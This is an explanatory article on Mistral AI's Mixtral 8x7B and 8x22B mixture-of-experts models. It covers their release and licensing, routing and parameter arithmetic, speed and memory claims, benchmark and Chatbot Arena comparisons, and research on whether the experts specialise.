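# Mixtral 8x7B and 8x22B: Mistral AI's open sparse mixture-of-experts models

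## The two models and how they work

Mistral AI, a company in Paris, released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 and Mixtral 8x22B in April 2024 as large language models that anyone could download and run. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes each new token using its parameters (or weights), the numbers it learned in training. Most open models of the time were dense, meaning that they used every parameter for every token. The Mixtral models are sparse mixtures of experts, which store far more parameters than they use for any one token. Mixtral 8x7B stores about 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token, while Mixtral 8x22B stores 141 billion and uses 39 billion.

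The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, while the number of active parameters, those used for a given token, determines how much arithmetic each token takes. Mistral argued that the design offers the quality of a large model with the computation of a small one. Readers can check much of the memory and arithmetic by hand because Mistral published the dimensions of Mixtral 8x7B.

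### Two releases by download link

Mistral released the model's files before explaining them. On Friday 8 December 2023, the company posted a link to a torrent, a peer-to-peer download, on the social network X. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Mixtral of experts* that the post had no additional context and that the download was 87 GB. The newsletter Interconnects reported that people tried to evaluate the model over the weekend, before there was official code to run it. On Monday 11 December, Mistral AI's announcement, *Mixtral of experts* (2023), gave the model's size, licence and test results. Mistral also released Mixtral 8x7B Instruct with the announcement. It had trained this version further to follow instructions; the version without that extra training is the base model. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), a technical paper released in January 2024,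 described the architecture.

Mistral released the larger model the same way, posting a bare link to a 281 GB download on 10 April 2024. Willison, in *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b*, called this the company's "standard operating procedure". Mistral announced the model on 17 April in *Cheaper, Better, Faster, Stronger* (Mistral AI, 2024), together with an instruct version. The new model could take in about 64,000 tokens of text at once, twice its predecessor's 32,000.

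Mistral AI retired both models on 30 March 2025, according to its documentation pages *Mixtral 8x7B* and *Mixtral 8x22B*. The pages direct developers to a newer model but still list the weights.

### What Mistral gave away and what it kept

Both models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source software licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the work, including commercially and inside closed products. It does not limit who may use the models or for what purpose. Mistral AI described it as the most permissive open-source licence, "allowing anyone to use the model anywhere without restrictions", which is slightly too strong because people who redistribute the files must include the licence text and mark the files they changed.

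Mistral AI released the weights but kept back nearly everything else that someone would need to make the model again. It said only that the training data came from the open Web. Jiang and colleagues add that the share of multilingual text was much higher than for Mistral 7B, the company's earlier dense model, and that Mixtral 8x7B trained on passages of up to 32,000 tokens. They do not give the number of training tokens, the sources or the training schedule, or say whether training started from the weights of Mistral 7B. They report that the instruct model was trained by supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, but they do not identify either dataset. Willison, in *Mixtral of Experts*, called the silence about training data "unsurprising but disappointing".

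Mistral AI's policy, according to its help site, is to keep assets such as training datasets and "training logic" proprietary, even for its open models. One reason it gives is to protect its intellectual property. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, which grades the company as a whole, scores it zero on disclosing how it acquires data.

For this reason, many people call the Mixtral models "open weights" and reserve "open source" for models that meet a stricter standard. The distinction rarely arises in ordinary software, because people read and change the same source code. But people outside the company can run and adjust a model's weights without knowing how they were produced. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the usual definition of open source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires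 a developer to release the parameters, the software used to prepare the training data and train the system, and all the training data that can legally be shared. The developer must describe in detail any data that cannot be shared.

The same document lists Mixtral among the systems that do not pass, with Meta's Llama 2 and xAI's Grok. The volunteers' method was rather rough. In the Open Source Initiative's *Initial Report on Definition Validation*, a forum thread about the reviews, the organisers explain that reviewers working without the developers often could not find the relevant documents. They classed Mixtral 8x7B as failing after consulting an outside list of model openness, because its data pre-processing code was not available under an approved licence. The Open Source Initiative later reported to its board that the reviewers had worked from drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, and it insists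 that the results are not a certification. There is still little doubt about the verdict, because the final text requires training code and an account of the data, and Mistral has published neither.

### One token through one layer

Mixtral is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, which consists of a stack of similar layers. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer revises that vector in two steps. First, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. Then the feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. Mixtral 8x7B has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model uses the vector to score all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary as candidates for the next token.

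Where a dense model has one feed-forward block per layer, Mixtral has eight, called "experts", and a small component called the router picks two of them for each token. Each expert is a block inside one layer of a single model, and nobody assigns it a subject. The word "expert" misled people from the start. VentureBeat, for example, wrongly told its readers that the technique combined different models, each specialising in a category of tasks.

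Suppose a token's vector $x$ reaches the feed-forward step of some layer. The router multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix $W_g$ to get eight scores, one per expert. Say they are 0.3, 2.0, −1.1, 0.4, 1.0, −0.2, 0.9 and −0.6. The router keeps the two highest, 2.0 and 1.0, and sets the other six to minus infinity. It then applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Here $e^2 = 7.39$ and $e^1 = 2.72$, so the shares are 7.39/10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 = 0.27. The other six experts get a share of exactly zero, so the model doesn't need to compute them. The second and fifth experts each process the whole vector, and the layer's output is 0.73 times the second expert's result plus 0.27 times the fifth's.

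Jiang and colleagues write the whole operation in one line:

$$y = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \mathrm{Softmax}(\mathrm{Top2}(x \cdot W_g))_i \cdot \mathrm{SwiGLU}_i(x)$$

Here *n* is 8, and SwiGLU is the type of feed-forward block used as an expert. The shares depend only on the gap between the two kept scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73 and 0.27. An expert that narrowly misses the top two contributes nothing, like the seventh expert in the example, which scored 0.9, just below the fifth.

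Each layer has its own router and eight experts, and the router selects two of those experts for every token. With 28 possible pairs in each of the 32 layers, two neighbouring words can pass through quite different experts.

Little of this was new in 2023. Noam Shazeer and colleagues introduced the sparsely gated layer, with its softmax over the top few scores, in 2017. GShard, a Google system from 2020, put such layers into a transformer with two experts per token. Jiang and colleagues say their design is closest to GShard, with two differences. Mixtral replaces every feed-forward block with a mixture of experts, while GShard replaced every other one. GShard also had a more elaborate rule for the second expert, whereas Mixtral treats both choices alike. The Mixtral formula also lacks the random noise that many designs since 2017 have added to the scores. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in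 Large Language Models* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes this noise as a way to make the router try different experts during training.

Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the rest undertrained. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective. For $N$ experts it is $N \sum_i D_i P_i$, where $D_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it. The penalty equals 1 when both are spread evenly and rises when the same experts get most of the tokens and the probability. Cai and colleagues list Mixtral 8x7B among the models trained with this penalty, at a weight of 0.01. The Mixtral paper does not mention one. Mistral may well have used it, but the company withheld its training recipe.

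### Counting the parameters

Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters, although its name could be read as eight models of 7 billion each, or 56 billion in all. The dimensions in the Mixtral paper account for the difference.

An expert consists of three matrices, each 4,096 by 14,336. Two of them each expand the token's vector from 4,096 numbers to 14,336. The block applies a smooth function to one of the results and multiplies it by the other, number by number. The third matrix then shrinks the product back to 4,096 numbers. Each expert therefore has 3 × 4,096 × 14,336, or 176 million, parameters, and the eight experts in each of the 32 layers have 45.1 billion in total.

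Everything other than the experts exists only once. The attention matrices hold about 42 million parameters per layer, or 1.34 billion across all layers. The input and output tables that convert between tokens and vectors add another 0.26 billion. The routers have 4,096 × 8 parameters each, about a million altogether. With the experts included, the total is 46.7 billion. The active count includes only two of the eight experts per layer, which hold 11.3 billion parameters, plus the same 1.6 billion shared parameters, for a total of 12.9 billion. Both totals match the figures that Mistral AI announced.

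The 8x22B announcement has no table of dimensions, but it gives 141 billion total parameters and 39 billion active ones, which is enough to work out how many belong to the experts and how many are shared. Assuming the model uses two of the eight experts in each layer, as 8x7B does (later descriptions confirm this), the 102 billion inactive parameters belong to the other six. One expert from every layer therefore adds up to 17 billion parameters, and all eight to 136 billion, which leaves about 5 billion shared. This also explains the names, since a model with a single expert per layer would have 17 + 5 = 22 billion parameters. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 7.2 billion, the size of Mistral 7B.

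Early reports misstated the parameter counts. Interconnects put Mixtral 8x7B at about 52 billion in total, and Techzine gave 8x22B 176 billion, with 44 billion active. Techzine's figures are 8 × 22 and 2 × 22, which count the 5 billion shared parameters once for every expert.

### Memory, speed and the "6x faster" claim

Based on the active parameter count, Mistral AI wrote that Mixtral 8x7B works "at the same speed and for the same cost as a 12.9B model". This is close to correct for arithmetic but wrong for memory, and whether it holds for speed depends on how many tokens the machine processes at a time.

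Any expert may be needed for the next token, so all 46.7 billion parameters of Mixtral 8x7B must be in memory. At 16 bits per parameter, they occupy 93 GB. (Willison's 87 GB is the same quantity in binary units.) The model is therefore too large for one 80 GB Nvidia H100, a leading data-centre graphics processor of the period, whereas a dense model of 12.9 billion parameters would need only 26 GB. Mistral AI puts 8x22B at 283 GB, which requires at least four H100s. Storing each parameter in four bits reduces this to 71 GB, with some loss of accuracy.

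Operators can also keep most experts in cheaper main memory and fetch them when needed, which is slower. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried this with a later model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in *MoE-CAP*, a benchmark for mixture-of-experts systems. The hardware cost nearly 60% less to buy, but the time per token rose from 0.058 to 0.15 seconds.

To produce a token, a processor must move weights from its memory to its arithmetic units. When it serves a single user, this transfer takes longer than the arithmetic, so Mixtral has the speed advantage Mistral described, because the processor moves only two experts per layer. But commercial servers usually process a batch, with one token from each of many conversations, so that every weight they fetch is used for several tokens. The extra tokens need no extra weights in a dense model, but Mixtral's router sends them to different experts, and the server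 has to fetch every expert that any of them uses.

If each token were routed to two of a layer's eight experts at random, a given expert would go unused by one token with probability 6/8, and by all of eight tokens with probability 0.75⁸, or 10%. Eight tokens together would therefore need about 90% of the layer's experts on average. The table extends the calculation to other batch sizes and compares the weights Mixtral must read with those read by a dense 70-billion-parameter model such as Llama 2 70B, which Mistral used for comparison.

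| Tokens processed together | Share of experts needed | Parameters read per step | Advantage over a dense 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 12.9 billion | 5.4 times |
| 2 | 44% | 21.3 billion | 3.3 times |
| 4 | 68% | 32.4 billion | 2.2 times |
| 8 | 90% | 42.2 billion | 1.7 times |
| 16 | 99% | 46.3 billion | 1.5 times |

These estimates are slightly pessimistic because real routers select some experts more often than others, which reduces the number of different experts in a batch. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) reports that, at moderate batch sizes, the time a layer takes grows almost linearly with the number of distinct experts it must fetch, and *BASE* (2026) treats that number as the main determinant of delay. Mixtral is especially affected because it has few, large experts. In the MoE-CAP measurements, a batch of eight activated 47% of the parameters of Qwen1.5-MoE,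 which has 60 smaller experts per layer, and 18% of those of DeepSeek-R1, which has 256.

With very large batches, the advantage returns. Once enough tokens share each fetched expert, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and Mixtral does only as much arithmetic per token as a dense 12.9-billion-parameter model. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* puts the threshold for a dense model at roughly 100 to 200 tokens on Nvidia hardware and, for a mixture-of-experts model, multiplies it by the ratio of stored to chosen experts. That ratio is four for Mixtral, so its threshold would be roughly 400 to 800 tokens. A long prompt can exceed that threshold even with one user, since the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. The saving is therefore real for a single user and for a very busy server, but much smaller in between. Jiang and colleagues claim faster inference only "at low batch-sizes"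 and higher throughput at large ones, and do not mention batch sizes in between.

The best-known claim from the launch is that Mixtral beats Llama 2 70B on most benchmarks "with 6x faster inference". The announcement doesn't give the hardware, software or batch size behind the speed figure. Dividing Llama 2's 70 billion parameters by Mixtral's 12.9 billion active parameters gives 5.4, so even the most favourable row of the table falls short of six. The paper published a month later doesn't include the sixfold speed-up. It reports five times fewer active parameters, and Jiang and colleagues add that this comparison leaves out memory use and how well the hardware is used. They also warn that routing adds overhead, as does loading weights when several experts share a device. The researcher Sebastian Raschka sensibly advises treating the active parameter count of any such model as a first approximation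 of the arithmetic, and running a benchmark to measure speed.

*LLM-Inference-Bench* (Chitty-Venkata, Raskar and colleagues, 2024), a study from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, timed Mixtral 8x7B against dense models of about 70 billion parameters on Nvidia's A100 and H100 processors. Mixtral processed more tokens per second. The paper describes it as effectively a 14-billion-parameter model, but that description is based on Mixtral's design, which uses two of eight experts for each token, and the test included no dense model of that size for comparison. The results support Mistral's claim that Mixtral is faster, but they don't confirm that it is six times faster.

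Mistral AI's claim that 8x22B is "faster than any dense 70B model" is weaker than the corresponding claim for the smaller model. It is consistent with 8x22B's 39 billion active parameters when one person uses the model. But under the same random-routing estimate, 8x22B reads about 84 billion parameters per step for a batch of only three tokens. A dense 70-billion-parameter model on equal hardware would then be faster, until the batch grew large enough that arithmetic, rather than reading parameters, limited speed again.

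## How strong they were: benchmark tests and user votes

Mistral AI made a bolder claim for the larger model than for the smaller one. In December 2023, it called Mixtral 8x7B the strongest open-weight model "with a permissive license". In April 2024, it described Mixtral 8x22B as more capable than any other open-weight model, including those with restrictive licences. This claim covered rivals such as Command R+, a model from the Canadian company Cohere that anyone could download but not use commercially.

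Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two unnamed models. This evidence supports Mistral's December claim. The April claim was doubtful when Mistral made it, and Meta released a stronger model the next day.

### Mistral's own tests

Jiang and colleagues mainly compared the 8x7B base model with Llama 2 70B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time. They reran every test on both models with their own software, so the conditions were the same for both, although Mistral AI chose those conditions. The table gives eight of the twelve results.

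| Benchmark | Task | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 69.9% | 70.6% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 69.6% | 74.4% |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | 29.3% | 40.2% |
| MBPP | Basic Python programming | 49.8% | 60.7% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage | 85.4% | 84.4% |
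| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 73.0% | 71.5% |
| WinoGrande | Working out which noun fits a gap in a sentence | 80.4% | 77.2% |

Mixtral beat Llama 2 70B on nine of the twelve benchmarks. The paper's claim in its abstract that Mixtral matched or beat Llama 2 70B on every benchmark is hard to reconcile with its 3.2-point deficit on WinoGrande.

Mixtral's large leads over Llama 2 were in mathematics and code, though some of these tests are small. HumanEval, for example, has 164 problems, of which Mixtral solved 66 and Llama 2 solved 48. On MMLU, the two models scored about the same in English, but Mixtral led by about 6 to 7 points on the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions, as expected given the extra multilingual text in its training data.

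Mixtral scored 15 points higher on MMLU than Llama 2 13B, which uses about as many parameters per token and scored 55.6%. Some of that gap must come from Mistral's data or training methods rather than from the sparse design, because the dense Mistral 7B scored 62.5% with about half as many parameters as Llama 2 13B.

Mixtral performed about as well as GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that then powered the free version of ChatGPT. Mixtral led on five of seven tests, but only its lead on MBPP (60.7% to 52.2%) exceeded 1.3 points. On MT-Bench, in which a language model grades chat answers out of ten, the instruct model scored 8.30 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 8.32. MT-Bench is too coarse to prove that Mistral had the best open model, as the company claimed from the 8.30. LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, reported in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) that MT-Bench could confidently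 separate only 22.6% of the possible pairs among 20 leading chat models.

Scores also depend heavily on the method. Jiang and colleagues give Mixtral 74.4% on GSM8K in one table and 58.4% in another. For the higher figure, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem and the testers scored only the most common final answer. This helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, which makes the right answer more likely to be the most common. Llama 2 70B gained the same 16 points, so Mixtral's lead stayed at 4.8 points. The method did change the lead on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, where Mixtral led by 3.2 points when the prompt contained no worked examples and by 0.7 when it contained 25.

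Mistral published most of its 8x22B results as charts. The announcement text gives two scores for the instruct model: 90.8% on GSM8K with a majority vote over eight answers, and 44.6% on MATH with a majority vote over four. Microsoft Azure's catalogue page for the base model, *mistralai-Mixtral-8x22B-v0-1*, lists public leaderboard scores of 77.8% on MMLU, 88.7% on HellaSwag, 84.5% on WinoGrande and 74.2% on GSM8K.

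Mistral's charts compared 8x22B with rivals including Llama 2 70B and Command R+. According to Synthedia's *Mistral's 8x22B LLM Mixes Performance with Efficiency*, 8x22B had the best MMLU score of the models shown but trailed Command R+ on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. In Mistral's own results, 8x22B therefore led on knowledge, mathematics and code, but not on every benchmark.

### New problems in place of old ones

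GSM8K has been public since 2021, so its questions may be in the training data of later models. Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), using 1,205 new problems called GSM1k. The company paid people to write them without help from any language model. The team matched the new problems to GSM8K in number of solution steps and size of answers. When other annotators tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones. A model that does worse on GSM1k is therefore probably better at GSM8K than at arithmetic in general.

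| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 55.2% | 54.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 59.1% | 55.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruct | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% |

Each Mixtral drop is small enough that chance could explain much of it, and all the drops shrink to between 0.2 and 1.6 points with a differently worded prompt. Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to the fact that nearly every Mistral model did worse on the new problems.

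The drop matters most for the comparison with Llama 2, because the Mixtral 8x7B base model's lead over the Llama 2 base model shrinks from 3.9 points on GSM8K to 1.3 on GSM1k. A 1.3-point lead is about 16 problems, too few to rule out chance, and the other prompt gives nearly the same result. Mixtral's advantage in grade-school arithmetic may therefore have been largely limited to one well-known test. GSM1k does not test competition mathematics or code, where Mixtral's leads were bigger.

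Leaked test questions may explain the drop, but the evidence is mixed. A model that had memorised the test should assign its text a high probability. Of all the models in this part of the study, the 8x22B base model assigned the GSM8K text the lowest probability and the 8x22B instruct model the highest, yet their drops were similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have collected training data resembling the benchmark, or used benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release. They still count Mistral's models among the strongest open ones after allowing for the drop, and the table supports this for 8x22B.

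### What users preferred in December 2023

On Chatbot Arena, a user types any prompt, reads two answers and votes for the better one before seeing which models wrote them. The site turns these votes into ratings on the scale that chess players use. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of votes for A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The predicted win rate depends only on the gap between two models' ratings. It is 50% when the ratings are equal and 64% for a model with a 100-point lead. Chess ratings give recent games more weight because players improve or decline, but a released model stays the same, so in December 2023 the operators switched to a method that ignores the order of the votes. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena*, this method finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a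 win for each model. The operators then repeat the calculation on random resamples of the votes to see how far each rating could move by chance.

On 22 December 2023, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct had a rating of 1121. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and the best version of GPT-3.5 Turbo both had 1117, and Llama 2 70B's chat version had 1077. Mixtral's 4-point lead over these two closed models corresponds to winning 50.6% of votes, which is effectively a tie. The Decoder's *You can now test Mixtral 8x7b and Gemini Pro for free* also described it as a tie at the time. The 44-point lead over Llama 2 corresponds to winning 56% of votes. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, at 1243, would be expected to beat Mixtral in two votes out of three.

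Mistral's claim is best tested against other open models. On 7 December, the day before Mixtral appeared, Tulu-2-DPO-70B had the highest rating among them at 1105, followed by Yi-34B-Chat at 1102. Neither had a standard permissive licence. The highest-rated model that did was OpenChat-3.5 at 1077, which its developers had built on Mistral 7B. Ratings across the leaderboard rose by a few points over the next two weeks, so Mixtral's real lead over OpenChat was closer to 40 points than 44. That clear margin supports the December claim as Mistral worded it.

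A month later, Jiang and colleagues dropped the qualification about licences and called Mixtral the best open-weight model "by a large margin". The leaderboard they reproduced has Mixtral only 11 points ahead of Tulu and Yi, both at 1110, which gives it an expected win rate of 51.6% against either. Tulu and Yi each had about 3,000 votes on 7 December, few enough that chance can shift a rating by roughly 12 points in either direction, so Mixtral's lead over them could have been due to chance. By 15 May 2024, a table of scores on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had Yi-34B-Chat at 1116 and Mixtral at 1114.

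### Command R+, Llama 3 and the April claim

Command R+ was already the highest-rated open-weight model on the Arena on 9 April 2024, the day before Mistral posted the 8x22B download link, as Willison noted in *Command R+ now ranked 6th on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena* (2024). The model had more than 13,000 votes, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Who Needs OpenAI's GPT-4?*. Mistral published its claim on 17 April, and Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April.

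The table compares the instruct versions of these models with Qwen1.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Arena ratings and MMLU scores come from the Hugging Face table. For Arena-Hard, a separate test, LMSYS selected 500 demanding, mostly technical prompts from Arena users. GPT-4 Turbo judged each model's answers against those of an early version of GPT-4, and the score is the estimated percentage of comparisons the model won.

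| Model | Arena rating, 26 April 2024 | Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1207 | 41.1 | 80.1% |
| Command R+ | 1192 | 33.1 | 74.0% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1153 | 36.1 | 77.4% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 1147 | 36.4 | 77.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1114 | 23.4 | 71.2% |

Mixtral 8x22B was never the top-rated open model in user votes. It trailed Command R+ by 45 rating points, which implies losing 56% of votes between the two, and Llama 3 by 60 points, which implies losing 59%. Its rating hardly changed over the next three weeks.

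8x22B did better in the other two columns. On MMLU it beat Command R+ by almost four points and was level with Qwen. On Arena-Hard it was slightly ahead of Command R+, but the margins of error overlap, as they do with Qwen and, barely, with Llama 3. Only its lead over 8x7B clearly exceeds the margins of error. Arena-Hard scores also depend on which model is the judge. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus, the score of 8x7B rose from 23.4 to 34.8, which put it above a version of GPT-4 that had previously been far ahead. (The comparison labels this row 8x22B, but 23.4 is the score of 8x7B.) The rankings from the GPT-4 judge agreed much better with those of human voters.

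Users can prefer a model that scores lower on tests, partly because their requests differ from the test questions. *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024), by the Arena's operator LMSYS, examined votes between Llama 3 70B and five of the best closed models. Llama 3 did best on open-ended writing and brainstorming and worst on mathematics and other tasks with definite answers. Its win rate fell from above 50% to the low 40s as prompts became more demanding. Its answers were also friendlier and used more exclamation marks, but these traits were only slightly more common in the contests it won, so tone is at most a partial explanation.

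The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 is a more extreme case. By 15 May its Arena rating was 1154, ten points above 8x22B. Yet it scored 20.6 on Arena-Hard against 36.4 for 8x22B, and solved 69.0% of the GSM1k problems against 84.6%. The votes were a reasonable guide for someone choosing a model for casual conversation, but a poor one for calculation or technical work.

Votes reflect what people like about answers to their own questions, including qualities that no answer key covers, but voters may miss mistakes. Benchmarks reveal mistakes, but only on the questions they contain. Developers can prepare for those questions, and they can also prepare for the Arena. In 2025 *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper led by Cohere researchers, argued that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Its most prominent example was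 Meta's preparation for Llama 4, a year after the ratings discussed here.

Llama 3 led 8x22B on benchmarks as well as in user votes, with the 70-billion-parameter version ahead on MMLU and GSM1k. Epoch AI's *Mixtral 8x22B*, a page in the research group's model database, retrospectively ranks 8x22B eighth across many benchmarks among the 48 models it had tracked by the time of release. The database includes closed models, so 8x22B could still have ranked near the top of the open ones.

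### How long each claim held

Mixtral 8x7B remained the strongest permissively licensed model for three to four months. In March 2024, xAI released Grok-1 under the same Apache licence, with a score of 73% on MMLU. Grok-1 was a base model more than six times as large and had no Arena rating, so it was a poor substitute for most users. The clear successor was Mixtral 8x22B, released in April, with an Arena rating 33 points higher than Mixtral 8x7B's. Among open-weight models under any licence, Mixtral 8x7B held a narrow lead until February, when Alibaba released Qwen1.5-72B.

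The April claim held for a much shorter time. Command R+ had the better Arena rating both before and after Mistral made the claim. On knowledge and mathematics tests, 8x22B could reasonably be ranked first, jointly with Qwen on MMLU, from 10 April, when its weights appeared, until Llama 3 arrived eight days later.

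## What the experts do: measurements inside the model

Nobody assigns subjects to the experts in Mixtral 8x7B, and training did not lead them to specialize in subjects such as mathematics or biology. The routers send texts about very different subjects to the eight experts in almost the same proportions. It is less clear why, or how the experts' roles differ. Researchers have since compared the experts' weights and removed experts to see which tasks the model then does worse, and in 2026 two teams looked for finer patterns in newer models. The studies of Mixtral examined 8x7B, not 8x22B.

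### Counting choices by subject

Jiang and colleagues tested whether experts specialize by topic, using The Pile, a public collection of texts grouped by source. They recorded which experts the routers chose in layers 0, 15 and 31 (the first, a middle and the last of the 32 layers). The distributions were very similar for biology abstracts from PubMed, philosophy papers and arXiv papers in all three layers. The researchers found no biology expert, meaning one that received a larger share of the tokens in PubMed abstracts than of those in philosophy papers.

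DM Mathematics, a set of computer-generated exercises, was a slight exception, mainly in the first and last layers. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to its artificial text and narrow range of language. This is plausible, because arXiv papers also contain a lot of mathematics but did not stand out.

The choice of expert did follow syntax to some extent. In sample passages, the tokens that make up "self" in Python code often went through the same expert, as did those of "Question" in English. The tokens that indent code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. This evidence comes from a few passages with tokens coloured by expert, so it is weaker than the counts by subject.

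The counts are also limited because they combine all the tokens in a subject. Two subjects can use every expert equally often even if different experts process different kinds of words. The result rules out an expert devoted to biology, but not finer specialisation.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how often consecutive tokens went to the same expert. If routing were random, two consecutive tokens would have the same first-choice expert one time in eight, or 12.5%. The second token would avoid both of the first token's experts with probability 6/8 × 5/7, or 54%, so the two tokens would share at least one expert 46% of the time. The table gives the range of measured rates across eight sources of text.

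| Layer | Same first choice | At least one expert in common |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.5% | 46% |
| 0 | 13.6–14.9% | 44.9–49.9% |
| 15 | 23.6–28.4% | 61.6–67.0% |
| 31 | 19.7–26.3% | 44.5–53.6% |

Expert choice in the first layer is close to random, but in layer 15 the first-choice expert repeats from one token to the next about twice as often as chance would predict. An operator who keeps most experts in slower memory can leave the last token's experts on the graphics processor, because in layer 15 the next token uses at least one of them nearly two-thirds of the time. The repetition is a problem for an operator who spreads the experts over several processors, because a run of tokens for one expert overloads its processor while others wait.

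### Signs of a common ancestor

Mixtral's experts resemble one another, which may help explain why the subjects did not separate. In *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024) turned each expert's weight matrices into lists of numbers and measured the cosine similarity between the lists, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Experts in the same layer of Mixtral mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.4 against each other. They scored about 0.6 against the corresponding feed-forward block of Mistral 7B, though less in some of the deeper layers. In DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, which their developers trained from scratch, the experts scored close to 0 against each other.

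The order of the neurons is stronger evidence that Mixtral's experts share an origin. Each expert has 14,336 neurons, and each neuron consists of an intermediate number and the weights that produce it and pass it on. Rearranging an expert's neurons would not change its output, so two experts with separate origins would have similar neurons in the same positions only by chance. For several layers, Lo and colleagues searched for the neuron order that would make two experts most alike. In Mixtral, the best order was close to the existing one, with an agreement of 0.75 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, the agreement was practically zero.

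Upcycling would explain both findings. To upcycle a dense model, a developer copies its feed-forward block into every expert, adds a new router and continues training, which makes the copies diverge. If they diverge in unrelated directions, the similarity between two experts should be the square of their similarity to the original. A similarity of 0.6 to the original would give 0.36 between experts, which is within the range that Lo and colleagues measured.

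Mistral has not disclosed how it initialized Mixtral, and Lo and colleagues conjecture that Mixtral was upcycled from Mistral 7B. The weights might look much the same if both models had instead been trained from an earlier, unreleased model. But experts initialized separately at random seem unlikely to have ended up with their neurons aligned.

### Why the subjects did not separate

*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini et al., 2024) proposes that upcycling also explains the even routing. The paper's own model, OLMoE-1B-7B, has 64 small experts per layer and uses eight for each token, so an expert with no preferences would receive 12.5% of the tokens from any subject. Many experts received far more or less than that, and one in the first layer received nearly all the tokens from arXiv papers. When the researchers ran the same count on Mixtral, every expert stayed close to its even share of 25%,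 whatever the subject or layer. Mixtral's experts also had weaker preferences for particular tokens.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that because Mixtral's experts started as copies of one block, they could not specialise as much as experts that start out different. Their source for the claim that Mixtral was made this way, a method called upcycling, is a 2023 item by Tianle Cai, *Mixtral from Mistral*, not a statement from Mistral AI.

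Their upcycling experiment supports the explanation only indirectly. They turned a dense model of about one billion parameters into a mixture of eight experts, with two active per token, and trained it on another 610 billion tokens. They also trained a model of the same design from scratch, which caught up after about 500 billion tokens and began to pull ahead at around 600 billion. An inherited starting point can evidently hold a model back in the long run. But the team compared the two models' performance, not how they routed different subjects. The contrast between OLMoE and Mixtral cannot settle the cause either, because they also differ in training data and in the number and size of their experts.

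The size of the experts may matter as much as their origin. Mixtral's router picks two of eight experts for each token in each layer, so an expert processes a quarter of all tokens on average, covering a wide range of text. Each layer also has only 28 possible pairs of experts, while OLMoE has more than four billion possible combinations per layer. Muennighoff and colleagues found that smaller experts also improved performance. Replacing eight experts with 32 of a quarter the size, with the same amount of computation, raised scores on HellaSwag and MMLU by around 10%. Going to 64 experts added only 1 to 2%.

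Grok-1 offers some support for this explanation. Like Mixtral, it has eight large experts per layer and uses two per token, but its experts' weights are unrelated. When Lo and colleagues ran all eight on the same tokens, the outputs were still very similar. They suspect that each expert is large enough to learn a little of everything. The finding rests mainly on a handful of tokens, so it is only weak evidence that training from scratch does not guarantee separate roles.

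A third possible cause is load balancing, because the penalty for uneven use of the experts could stop any of them from specialising in a whole subject. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest this may be why earlier studies, including Mistral's, found so little specialisation. Developers cannot easily drop the penalty, though. When the team left it out, the first layer initially sent every token to a single expert, and most of the others remained almost unused.

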